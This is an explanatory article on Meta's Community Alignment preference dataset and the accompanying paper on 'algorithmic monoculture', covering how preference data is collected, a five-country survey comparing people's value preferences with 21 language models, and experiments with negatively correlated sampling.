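# Meta's Community Alignment Dataset and Its Position on Algorithmic Monoculture

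## Background: how human preferences are collected and what Meta published

Community Alignment is a public dataset of people's choices between chatbot answers. Meta, which develops the Llama family of language models (the programs that chatbots run on), released it alongside a research paper, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that leading models answer everyday questions with much the same values, and that the usual method of collecting human preferences therefore cannot record how much people differ.

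Zhang and colleagues submitted the preprint on 13 July 2025. The abstract of a workshop version from that summer, also titled *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, put the dataset at almost 200,000 comparisons. The count of 233,319 comes from the later version, published at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026. Meta had introduced the Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025 in a blog post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), which claimed that they refused fewer political questions and leaned less to one side.

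The blog post is a company's statement about its product, while the paper is less closely tied to Meta. Most of its authors worked at FAIR, Meta's fundamental research laboratory, and others worked in the company's governance, AI, social issues research and AI policy teams. Two also had university affiliations, and one was independent. People close to policy therefore contributed to the paper, but it does not commit Meta to training Llama on the dataset or adopting the authors' view of whom a chatbot should serve.

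### From a choice to a trained model

A model that has only learned to continue text makes a poor assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a large Llama model at this stage. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied the right name and then went on to write about governors, plant breeders' rights and the calendar. Developers correct this with further training, part of which uses human preferences.

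A person sees a prompt, such as a request for travel advice, and a candidate set, usually two to four answers, and picks the best one. Each record in a preference dataset holds the prompt, the candidates and the choice. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) describes how developers often reduce a ranking to pairs of one "chosen" and one "rejected" answer. These pairs don't record how strongly the person preferred the chosen answer.

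In the standard recipe, a second model, the reward model, then learns to predict the choices by giving every answer a numerical score r. Under the usual Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that a person picks answer A over answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on the chosen and rejected answers, but they depend on the same records. According to Lambert, preference training is now one stage among several. It mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to specify, while separate training on tasks with checkable answers improves performance in areas such as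 mathematics.

This recipe can lose human disagreement in two places, and the Meta paper concerns the less familiar one.

Averaging preferences across people hides minority preferences, which is a familiar problem. If 60 percent of people prefer A and 40 percent prefer B, a single reward model gives A the higher score, and training pushes the language model towards A for everybody. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that averaging treats variation between people as noise when it is information. A dataset that records which person made which choice partly solves this problem, because a developer can then fit different scores for different people.

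The other loss happens earlier, when somebody chooses the candidate answers. The formula depends only on differences between scores, and the data can determine those differences only for qualities that varied among the candidates. If the candidates didn't include the answer a person wanted, knowing who chose which answer doesn't help recover that preference.

### Temperature sampling

Language models normally generate the candidates by temperature sampling. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature, T, changes the probabilities before the draw by making each probability p proportional to p^(1/T). If two tokens have probabilities of 90 and 10 percent at a temperature of one, they have probabilities of 75 and 25 percent at two, and nearly 99 and 1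 percent at one half. Close to zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token. The developer runs this process once for each candidate, using the same prompt, and each run is independent of the others.

Raising the temperature varies a model's wording, but not necessarily its content. Condolence messages from the same model, for example, can differ in every phrase without any of them mentioning God. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) measured something similar with book reviews in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*. They took 742 books with human reviews on Goodreads and had five models review the same books, up to ten times per setting, at temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5. The average sentiment of the human reviews varied across the whole scale from book to book. In one comparison, reviews by a Llama 2 chat model averaged above 0.85 out of 1 for most books, including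 books that human readers disliked. Neither changing the temperature nor telling the model to write as a particular person solved this. Wu and colleagues suspect that preference training itself causes the narrowing. If they are right, developers collect new preferences over answers that earlier preferences have already narrowed.

### The answer nobody could choose

Zhang and colleagues illustrate their argument with the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss." One group of users wants a reply that affirms their religious beliefs, such as "May the love and support of your faith bring you strength". Another group wants a secular reply, such as "Remember that healing takes time". A developer who wants to serve both groups samples some answers from a model, asks people to choose, and trains on the choices. If the model almost never produces the religious answer, the candidate sets contain only secular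 ones. The religious users still choose something, perhaps the warmest or shortest reply, so the dataset records a preference for warmth or brevity, and adding more raters cannot reveal who wanted the religious answer.

A hypothetical example shows how far that last claim holds. Suppose the model gives the religious reply once in a hundred draws. A set of four independent draws then contains at least one about 4 percent of the time, since 1 − 0.99⁴ is roughly 0.039. If a thousand people all rate the same set, there is about a 96 percent chance that none of them is offered the religious answer. If each person gets a fresh set, about 39 of them are offered it. More raters help in that case, but slowly and at great expense. So the argument holds strictly when the answer is missing from the sets altogether, and in practice whenever it is rare. In the paper's wording, the model must produce both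 kinds of answer at "non-negligible rates".

Pollsters know well that the options on a questionnaire affect what they can learn about opinion. Preference datasets are unusual in that a language model writes the options.

The argument so far holds only if people differ over the answers to ordinary prompts and models leave some of those answers out, so the researchers ran a large survey before building anything. Their remedy also requires models to be capable of producing the missing answers. They maintain that models have learned about other values but do not express them by default, so asking one model for several deliberately different answers at once (negatively correlated, or NC, sampling) can bring them out.

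### What "algorithmic monoculture" has meant

The paper's title borrows the term "algorithmic monoculture" from research on a different problem. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, used it to describe many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. Earlier writers had compared this to farming, where a single disease can wipe out a uniform crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that harm can arise even without such a shock.

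In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluator or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either evaluator. The firms then pick in random order, each taking the best remaining candidate on its list. If both use the algorithm, the firm that picks second gets the second candidate on the same list, errors included, whereas its own evaluator would have judged the remaining candidates independently. They prove that, under two conditions on how the rankings err, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does best to use regardless of what the other firm does, even though the two hires would have been better on average if both firms had used their own evaluators.

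*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extended the term to cover similar systems as well as identical ones, such as systems that share training data or an underlying model. It also shifted attention from the firms to the applicants. Its measure divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. Suppose three employers each reject half of all applicants. All three would reject one applicant in eight if they decided independently but half if their decisions were identical, so identical decisions would give a measure of four. In the paper's experiments, sharing training data reliably raised the measure. Sharing an underlying model raised it only sometimes, depending on how developers adapted the model.

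Zhang and colleagues go further and use the term in what they call a broad sense, to mean that many language models yield the same outcomes, whether or not they share an algorithm. This also differs from the "generative monoculture" of Wu and colleagues, in which a single model's output is less varied than the human text it learned from.

The earlier results on monoculture concern decisions about people, where the harm is a worse set of hires or an applicant whom everyone rejects. They don't show that anyone is worse off because two chatbots give similar advice on grief, so the Meta paper's case for harm has to rest on its own experiments. Research on the older sense of the term continues separately. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) still treats monoculture as a problem of correlated errors, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in one kind of hiring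 market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there.

### Two axes of human values

To test whether models leave answers out, the researchers sorted answers by the values in them, using a method from political science. The World Values Survey has questioned people around the world since the early 1980s, and Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used its results to place countries on a map with two axes.

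One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and measures how important a role religious doctrine plays in a society, according to the description that accompanies the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023). The other runs from survival to self-expression values. The World Values Survey explains it as people's independence from family obligations in planning their lives, while Zhang and colleagues contrast individual autonomy with economic and physical security. The two replies to the grieving user sit at opposite ends of the first axis. On the second axis, a student who asks which degree to take might get one answer recommending the subject they love and another recommending the subject that leads to a steady income.

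The authors acknowledge that two axes do not cover all human values. They chose these two to establish what they call a "strong negative result". The axes are among the broadest and best-documented differences in values, and they correlate with common political divides, so a preference dataset should at least capture them. If it doesn't, there is little reason to trust it with subtler differences. A dataset that captured both axes might still miss a great deal.

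The map also describes societies, so differences between the averages of Brazil and France do not show that two Brazilians want different things from a chatbot. The researchers did not assume that the map's axes would carry over to chatbot answers, and used the survey to find out.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to serve people whose values and preferences conflict. Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three forms of it, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still uses their scheme to organise the field.

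Under Overton pluralism, a single answer covers the whole range of reasonable views. For example, a model asked whether it is wrong to eat meat sets out the main positions without picking one. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. Somebody has to decide which views count as reasonable, and if they choose badly, weak positions can appear equal to strong ones.

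A model with steerable pluralism adopts a particular view on request. For example, if a Catholic user asks for advice on a divorce in light of Church teaching, the model bases its advice on that teaching. Personalising a chatbot to one user or adapting it to one culture is also a form of steerable pluralism. The danger is stereotyping people based on a broad label such as nationality.

Distributional pluralism means that a model's answers match the spread of views in a population. If 70 percent of a country favours a policy, about 70 percent of the model's answers favour it. This is more useful for researchers testing a questionnaire on simulated respondents than for a general chatbot. Nobody has settled which population a chatbot should match, and it would express harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

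Zhang and colleagues treat the ability to learn diverse preferences as a precondition for all three and do not choose between them. The claim is most convincing for steering, because a model that has never learned what religious users prefer cannot produce it when asked. It is weaker for the other two if it is read as a claim about preference datasets in particular. Sorensen and colleagues suggest finding the Overton window by polling people for their own answers, and matching a population by training on more text from it or on survey results. None of these methods uses a set of candidate responses. Preference datasets are still the main tool in current practice, however, so a fault in them affects most of what developers do.

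There is also some evidence that ordinary training makes matters worse. In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) found that current methods of teaching models to follow instructions make them harder to steer towards subjective judgements and worse at matching a population. Models without that training did better on both counts but followed instructions poorly.

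Zhang and colleagues train models towards traditional or survival values to test the data. They do not recommend steering a model to every preference it can learn, or releasing a model optimised for one end of either axis.

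## The survey: 15,000 people compared with 21 language models

Before the main survey, Zhang and colleagues ran a pilot with about 200 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. To learn which values affect what people want from a chatbot, they tested four candidates from social science: views on gender roles and marriage, individualism versus collectivism, and the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions. Participants judged ready-made answers to ten everyday prompts and could describe a better answer if none suited them. For four more prompts, they wrote their preferred answer, and the researchers coded the values in those answers. The Inglehart-Welzel dimensions most clearly separated people's preferences, so the researchers built most of the main survey around them.

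This was a sensible way to look for a blind spot in preference datasets, but it concentrated the survey on axes where the researchers already expected people to differ. The results therefore don't show how much people disagree about chatbot answers in general.

### How the survey scored people

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each country, matching the national population on age, gender, education and region, and also on race in the United States. Each person saw 20 prompts drawn at random from a pool of 60. The prompts were ordinary requests, such as help with a budget, a summary of *The Great Gatsby* or a funny wedding toast.

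Every prompt came with four short answers, all written by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model. One was the default answer the model gave when the researchers asked only for two or three sentences. For the other three, they asked the model for several answers reflecting different perspectives on a value dimension, then hand-picked one for each pole and one balanced answer. Of the 60 sets of answers, 42 (70 percent) varied along one of the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions. Professional translators put the prompts and answers into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, and half of the Indian participants read them in English.

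One prompt was a request for a three-day New York itinerary. The survival answer recommended famous landmarks and well-known restaurants, and advised against unfamiliar neighbourhoods. The self-expression answer suggested art museums and underground music venues in Brooklyn. The balanced answer combined landmarks with wandering through Chinatown and Little Italy.

A self-expression or secular-rational choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a survival or traditional choice 0. A person's position on each axis was the average of their scores on that axis. Suppose a participant picks the self-expression answer for the New York trip and for a living room makeover, the balanced answer for a new wardrobe, and the survival answer for a business idea. Their average is 0.625. If the same person's choices on three history and science questions score 0, 0.5 and 1, their position on the traditional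 versus secular-rational axis is 0.5. The main analysis excludes prompts where the person chose the default answer.

In all five countries, most people's scores were near the balanced middle of the map, and a substantial share were in each of the four corners. Zhang and colleagues read this as substantial variation in the values people prefer.

### How the survey scored the models

The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Qwen and Mixtral. Each model answered every prompt 20 times at a temperature of one. Because the models wrote freely instead of choosing from the four answers, the researchers used GPT-4o to compare each reply with the balanced answer that people had seen for that prompt. A reply scored 1 if GPT-4o judged it more secular-rational, or more self-expressive, than the balanced answer, and 0 if less so.

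Because a judge model can favour whichever answer it reads first, GPT-4o made each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the two verdicts conflicted, the researchers used the one to which GPT-4o had assigned the higher probability, and scored the comparison 0.5 only if the probabilities were exactly equal. On the curated answers, GPT-4o matched the researchers' own labels 80 to 84 percent of the time on the traditional versus secular-rational axis and 88 to 91 percent on the other axis, depending on the language.

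In English, nearly all models gave responses that expressed secular-rational and self-expression values. The same was mostly true in French, Italian and Portuguese, though the models varied more. In Hindi, some models' responses shifted towards traditional and survival values. For example, when asked to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, the small Llama 3.1 8B model praised civic engagement and inclusivity in English but emphasised free access, neutrality and saved time in Hindi. The judge was about as accurate in Hindi as in English on the labelled answers, so weaker judging in Hindi probably doesn't explain the shift. The values a model expresses therefore depend partly on the language of the conversation, and the paper's case for a monoculture is strongest in English.

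The scale also scores people and models differently. A person scores 1 only by choosing an answer that the researchers had selected as clearly secular or self-expressive, while a model scores 1 if its reply leans even slightly further that way than the balanced answer. A person who always wants balance gets 0.5 every time, but a model whose replies are always close to balanced gets a mix of ones and zeros, or all ones if every reply leans slightly toward the secular or self-expressive side. The model scores therefore show the direction of a lean much better than its size.

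They also depend on a single reference answer per prompt. If the balanced answers were a little more traditional than a neutral reader would expect, all 21 models would look more secular. Random mistakes by the judge, GPT-4o, would pull the models towards the middle and hide some of their lean, while a bias it shared with the models it judged could exaggerate that lean. The test of the judge's accuracy used short answers chosen because they differed clearly, and these are probably easier to place than a model's free reply. Zhang and colleagues advise against reading much into small differences between models.

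### What the 41 percent counts

The paper's best-known figure is that the models' English answers align with only 41 percent of human preferences. Nobody in the survey rated the 21 models' replies, so this figure is not the share of people who were satisfied with them.

To get the 41 percent figure, the researchers took the models' lowest score on each axis and counted the people who scored at or above both minimums. Suppose, for illustration, that the lowest model scores were 0.60 for secular-rational values and 0.55 for self-expression. A person with scores of 0.65 and 0.60 would count as aligned. The participant in the earlier example, with 0.5 and 0.625, would not, because 0.5 is below the first minimum. So the 41 percent are people whose average choices fall in the same region of the map as the models' average answers.

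This method can overstate how well the models match people. The two minimums can come from different models, so the region may be larger than the area any single model covers. The region also has no upper limit, so a person who chose the most secular and self-expressive answer every time would count as aligned even if no model answered that way.

However, the remaining 59 percent are not all traditional or survival-minded. If the minimums are above 0.5, as in the illustration, someone who always chose the balanced answer falls outside the region. Most people's scores were near the middle, so the figure could be quite sensitive to the lowest model's score. It also doesn't measure how much people would mind falling outside the region. A person who prefers a balanced travel plan may be happy with a slightly adventurous one.

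### The default answer that many people preferred

A result in the appendix complicates the headline finding. When Llama's default answer was one of the four options, people in every country surveyed chose it more than 25 percent of the time, the rate expected if they had chosen at random.

| Country | Choices that went to the default answer | Choices left per axis, per person (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
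| United States | 61% | 2.7 |
| Italy | 53% | 3.3 |
| France | 51% | 3.4 |
| Brazil | 45% | 3.9 |
| India | 35% | 4.6 |

(The last column assumes that each person saw 14 prompts on the two dimensions, split evenly between them, and chose the default equally often on all kinds of prompt.)

Zhang and colleagues left these choices out of the main analysis because the default answer usually leaned secular-rational or self-expressive. Including it would have given people two options on one side and one on the other, which would have pushed their scores towards the side with two. This is a good reason, because a study of which values people prefer should offer each pole equally often.

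As a check, they also put the default choices back. The scores then shift towards self-expression, as expected, but in every country a significant share of people remain on the survival side, and the traditional versus secular-rational axis stays balanced. The exclusion alone therefore does not explain the spread in people's scores.

Excluding the default choices matters when judging whether models serve people badly. The 41 percent figure is based on scores that reflect only what people chose when they did not want the standard answer, which in the United States was a minority of the time. If the default choices counted, more people would probably fall inside the models' region, since the default answers lean the same way as the models. The 61 percent figure counts choices and the 41 percent figure counts people, so the two do not contradict each other. But a reader who knew only the 41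 percent figure would probably not guess that Americans picked an ordinary Llama answer more often than the three alternatives combined.

People may also have chosen the default for reasons unrelated to values. One prompt asked how to change a flat tyre. The survival answer introduced a step-by-step guide but gave no steps. The balanced answer offered to explain the steps and encouraged the user to consider becoming more self-sufficient, and the self-expression answer described tyre-changing as potentially meditative. Only the default gave the steps, which were to loosen the nuts, jack up the car and fit the spare. Anyone with a flat tyre would choose it, whatever their views on religion or personal freedom. The New York prompt had a milder version of this problem, since only the default gave a day-by-day plan.

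A large vote for the default is weak evidence that people share its values, because the default was sometimes the only useful answer. The vote is also weak evidence for the paper's view, because the survey did not offer an equally useful traditional answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have judged answers on grounds other than the values under study, and might have used different criteria for their own questions.

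### How much of the spread reflects lasting differences

Excluding the default choices also reduces the number of answers behind each person's position, as the last column of the table shows. A typical American's position on each axis is then an average of about three answers, which is a rough measure of that person's values.

If people in a country had no preferences and picked among the three curated answers at random, with three choices per axis, about 14 percent of them would still land in each of the four corners of the map, and the rest would fall on the lines between them. Their scores would form a cloud centred on "balanced" with a noticeable group in every corner, which is also the general shape of the real scores.

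This does not show that the participants chose at random. Their strong preference for the default suggests that many read the answers with some care, and people in the pilot expressed different values in answers they wrote themselves. People may also have real preferences that change with the subject, such as caution about money and adventure on holiday. A plot of averages cannot separate these possibilities from lasting differences between people. That would require knowing whether people who chose the traditional answer on one prompt tended to choose it on others.

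The same issue affects the comparison with the models, because each model's score averages its answers over the whole set of prompts, about 21 per axis if the two dimensions had equal shares. Chance therefore moves a model's score much less than a person's, and the models would form a tighter group even if they were as varied as people. The two plots overstate the real difference in spread by an unknown amount. The models' shared position on one side of the map is better evidence, because averaging over more prompts does not push scores towards a corner.

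The five countries also had similar distributions on the axes, although the axes come from questions on which nations differ sharply, such as the importance of God and whether abortion is justifiable. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because their prompts were everyday and non-political. If so, a separate chatbot for each country would do little to serve the differences they found, because people within the same country disagree about things like travel plans. The distributions would also look similar if chance produced much of the spread. Either way, the researchers were right to test the axes on chatbot answers first.

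### Other evidence that models answer alike

A separate line of research measures how similar models' answers are, without sorting them by values. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots. They gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and reported 25 of the models in detail. They compared answers using software that turns each text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning, then calculated how closely the lists point in the same direction. Identical texts score 1, and unrelated ones score near 0.

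Answers from the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Across different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, scored 0.81 and used some of the same phrases to describe a range of iPhone cases. When the 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river. These results support the claim that using models from several companies doesn't guarantee much variety.

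How much these results support the claim depends on what counts as a high similarity score. Jiang and colleagues report that random answers to different requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but only as a reference for the scale. For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, took pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 percent scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often. Much of the apparent sameness therefore comes from answering the same question in similar prose, but this does not explain all of it.

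Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that nobody had measured how varied people's answers to these requests would be. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so human writers might often choose it too. The researchers tried to collect human answers for three prompts, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so they did not use them.

The Meta survey includes people, which gives it an advantage over a study of models alone. But it compares what people choose with what models write, so it can't show whether people would have written more varied answers themselves. The two kinds of evidence also measure different things. For example, two travel plans can recommend different cities and still favour adventure over safety.

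*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reports in its review of earlier work that researchers have most consistently blamed this sameness on post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Wu and colleagues similarly suspect that preference training narrows what models write.

### Whether the result would hold on another test

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that small changes in how a test of models' cultural values presents its questions can change the result. If that applies here, the positions of the 21 models on the map might depend a good deal on the survey's design.

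Zhang and colleagues respond that their aim is to find out whether a gap between what people prefer and what models produce harms the collection of preferences, not to give a complete account of models' values. Such tests often give models a questionnaire designed for people, but earlier work by Röttger and colleagues had shown that models' questionnaire answers often don't match the values in their ordinary replies. Zhang and colleagues therefore scored ordinary replies.

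The reply is convincing for the paper's main argument, because a developer who collects preferences in English with these models needs to know what the models write in that setting, even if they would write something else in another. It is less convincing as a defence of the 41 percent figure, which, like any measurement, may depend on the method. The shift in Hindi shows that changing the language alone can change some models' results, and a different set of balanced answers or a different judge might change them too.

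Another limit is that the models in the survey date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones have superseded all of them. The closest thing to an update comes from Schaeffer and colleagues, who repeated the similarity measure on 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. When the models were asked for metaphors on 12 topics, answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, in line with the original finding, so this kind of repetition evidently persists in newer models. But the test did not score values, so it doesn't show whether current models would still fall in the secular-rational and self-expression corner.

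Other recent work suggests that the range of views in a model's answers also depends on what the model knows about the user. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) broke people's free-form replies to subjective questions into separate claims and checked how many of those claims a model's answer covered. Answers covered fewer claims when the user revealed a belief of their own. Most prompts in the Meta survey revealed no such belief, so its results describe how models answer users whose beliefs they don't know.

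## The training experiments and the dataset built on them

A developer who wants raters to see answers that a model rarely writes can either sample far more candidates or ask the model for variety. Zhang and colleagues took the second approach with NC sampling, in which one model writes all the candidates in a single reply, so each answer can differ from the ones before it. The prompt in their experiments is one sentence, "Generate four responses that represent diverse values", followed by a note on how to separate the answers. It does not mention religion, security, or anything else from the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions.

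The paper shows candidate sets for the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" At a temperature of one, all four of GPT-4o's answers opened with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. In GPT-4o's NC set, one answer welcomed the chat, one steered the user back to the task, one suggested just five minutes of work and one favoured slowing down. The instruction worked less well on Qwen 2.5, whose four NC answers all encouraged a break.

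Coverage is the share of candidate sets that contain at least one answer expressing a given value. On the survey's everyday prompts, 15 percent of sets of four temperature-sampled answers included a traditional answer and 30 percent included a survival answer, averaged over the models. NC sampling raised these figures to 60 and 53 percent.

If every prompt were equally likely to produce a traditional answer, 15 percent coverage would mean that about 4 percent of single answers were traditional, because 1 − 0.96⁴ is about 0.15. Sets would then need about 23 independently drawn answers each to reach 60 percent coverage, and more if some prompts almost never produce a traditional answer. Few raters could compare 23 answers carefully, and the instruction reaches 60 percent with far fewer. Even with the instruction, 40 percent of sets have no traditional answer and 47 percent have no survival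 answer.

### Training a model towards one value

To test whether wider coverage changes what a model can learn, the researchers took prompts from PRISM, a 2024 dataset that they call the most diverse open dataset before their own. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), PRISM's 1,500 participants from 75 countries wrote their own prompts and rated answers from up to four models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

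The experiment kept the opening prompts, 5,463 for training and 608 for testing, but replaced the human ratings with those of a judge model, GPT-4o. The judge compared the candidate answers for each prompt in pairs, and the one that best expressed a target value, such as traditional values, became the chosen answer. The judge represents a group of users who always want the same thing, which should be an easy case for a training method.

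The researchers prepared three versions of the candidates: temperature-sampled answers from Llama 3.3 70B, PRISM's original temperature-sampled answers from 21 models, and NC answers from Llama 3.3 70B. They used each version to adapt two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B (the numbers give their size in billions of parameters), in four ways:

- Prompt steering leaves the model unchanged and puts ten example prompts, with their chosen answers, into its instructions.
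- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate the chosen answers.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO), applied here after SFT, makes chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), also applied after SFT, has the model write four new answers to a prompt, scores each against an answer from the dataset, and makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

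The judge then compared each adapted model's answers with the original model's. A win rate of 0.5 means no change.

| Target value, method and model | One model, temperature sampling | 21 models, temperature sampling | One model, NC sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional, SFT + DPO, 70B | 0.498 | 0.529 | 0.816 |
| Self-expression, SFT + DPO, 8B | 0.676 | 0.632 | 0.958 |
| Survival, SFT + GRPO, 8B | 0.492 | 0.650 | 0.796 |
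| Secular-rational, SFT + GRPO, 70B | 0.486 | 0.500 | 0.546 |
| Survival, prompt steering, 8B | 0.401 | 0.494 | 0.428 |

Training the 70B model towards traditional values with SFT and DPO left its win rate unchanged at 0.498 when the answers were temperature-sampled from one model. The win rate rose to only 0.529 with answers from 21 models, but to 0.816 with negatively correlated (NC) answers.

The paper's standard errors give a rough breakdown of these numbers into wins, losses and ties, assuming one comparison per test prompt and half a point for a tie. After training on the one-model data, about 96 percent of comparisons were ties. After training on the NC data, the judge found the trained model's answer more traditional about 64 percent of the time, called nearly all the rest ties, and almost never favoured the original model's answer. A win rate near 0.5 mostly reflects pairs of answers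 that the judge could not separate. This fits the paper's explanation. When four candidates are equally secular, the label "most traditional" goes to one of them more or less at random, so training has no consistent pattern to pick up.

NC data gave the highest win rate in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model. The exception is prompt steering of the 8B model towards survival values, where NC examples scored 0.428 and examples from the 21 models scored 0.494. Both figures are below 0.5, so the examples moved the answers slightly away from survival values. For the 70B model, NC examples scored 0.530 and the others 0.523, a difference well within the margin of error.

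Gains on secular-rational values were small, with NC win rates between 0.538 and 0.701. The models already lean toward these values, which leaves less room for improvement. The paper's summary that NC data gives fine-tuned models win rates of around 70 to 90 percent fits the other three values much better.

Temperature-sampled data also worked to some extent. With answers from 21 models, every fine-tuned model scored between 0.600 and 0.650 on survival values. The paper's claim that standard methods "cannot learn" such preferences from this data is too strong, though the methods clearly learn them less well from it.

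The GRPO runs also differed in the penalty that limits how far training can move a model from its starting point. The researchers set it as much as eight times higher for temperature-sampled data, because otherwise the models tended to collapse into refusals or answer "no" to almost everything. A higher penalty would itself limit the win rate, but NC data still did better where the penalties were equal. For the 8B model and traditional values, for example, it scored 0.827, against 0.512 for temperature-sampled answers from one model.

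### One judge, used twice

GPT-4o both labelled the training data and scored the results, which looks circular. Zhang and colleagues reply that the experiment tests whether a method can learn the labeller's preferences from a given set of candidates. Even if GPT-4o's labels for traditional values are odd, a method should still be able to learn them. On 120 hand-labelled pairs, GPT-4o was 86 percent accurate on the traditional versus secular-rational axis and 78 percent on the other axis.

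The defence holds for comparing the three versions of the data. It doesn't establish that people with traditional values would like the trained model's answers, because nobody asked them, and the win rate doesn't measure whether the answers stayed useful. The printed examples also suggest that a model might win on its opening phrase alone. On a question about organic food, one 8B model trained towards secular-rational values on NC data began its answer "From a scientific perspective", which a judge could easily reward. When the researchers collected Community Alignment, they told the model to leave out such openings.

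The authors concede that their positive result is weaker than their negative one, because success on two axes does not show that NC sampling helps with other preferences. They expect later work with the dataset to provide the most meaningful validation.

### How Meta collected the dataset

Community Alignment records real people's judgments of NC-sampled answers. A data-labelling company hired annotators in the survey's five countries and paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. The first wave ran from 10 April to 5 May 2025. The second ran from 19 September to 7 October and targeted groups under-represented in the first.

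Annotators began with supplied prompts and then wrote their own. They were told to follow their personal opinion and to raise topics important to them, such as work, religion, family or politics. Conversations lasted two to four turns, and Llama 3.3 70B wrote every answer. Annotators chose among three NC answers and one default answer in the first turn, and among four NC answers in later turns. The project removed more than 350 annotators who repeatedly failed its checks, which included prompts where only one of the four answers was relevant.

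Each of the resulting 233,319 comparisons is a choice among four answers, which yields three pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer, or about 700,000 pairs in all. The table compares the dataset with PRISM and with HH, a widely used dataset that the AI company Anthropic built from judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness.

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
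| Share not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Written feedback | None | On whole conversations | On 44% of comparisons |

OpenAI's Collective Alignment data, also from 2025, is smaller and had a narrower purpose. About a thousand people ranked answers to value-laden prompts so that OpenAI could compare their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave.

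### What the design makes possible

The overlap between annotators is new in a general preference dataset. If everyone responds to different prompts, a researcher can't easily tell disagreement between people from differences between the prompts, but the disagreement is visible when ten people choose from the same four answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of research that treats training on preferences as a kind of collective decision, explains that when annotators inherently disagree, fitting a reward model means combining their preferences, much as an election combines votes. Different ways of combining them can produce different winners.

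Community Alignment can test only some of these ways, because annotators marked only their favourite of four replies. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out that the order of the other three is unknown. Suppose four of ten people choose a religious reply and the other six split evenly between two secular ones. The religious reply has the most votes, but the data can't show whether all six would have ranked it below both secular replies. PRISM's ratings do show how a person compares the replies, but each prompt has ratings from only one person.

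Developers can use the written explanations to learn why a person chose a reply. A grieving user, for example, might choose one because it is religious or because it is short. The larger number of choices per person lets researchers fit a model to one individual's preferences and still have enough data left to test it. The languages matter because the only other open multilingual dataset of human preferences that the authors knew of, OpenAssistant, is mostly in English and Spanish.

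### Who took part, and what they discussed

All the instructions were in English, and annotators had to write their explanations in English so that the company's staff could check them. The company also screened applicants for some English proficiency. The Hindi data therefore come from Hindi speakers who also know English, and the authors warn that the preferences may not represent places where people speak no English.

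In every country, between 74 and 82 percent of the annotators had completed post-secondary or graduate education. The researchers had hoped to match education levels to those of each country's AI users but could not recruit the right mix. They selected subsets of annotators, 2,215 people in total, that are balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but not on education or politics. In the American subset, 34 percent called themselves left-leaning and fewer than 15 percent right-leaning. Since the Inglehart-Welzel axes correlate with political divides, this imbalance may leave some of the preferences that motivated the dataset underrepresented.

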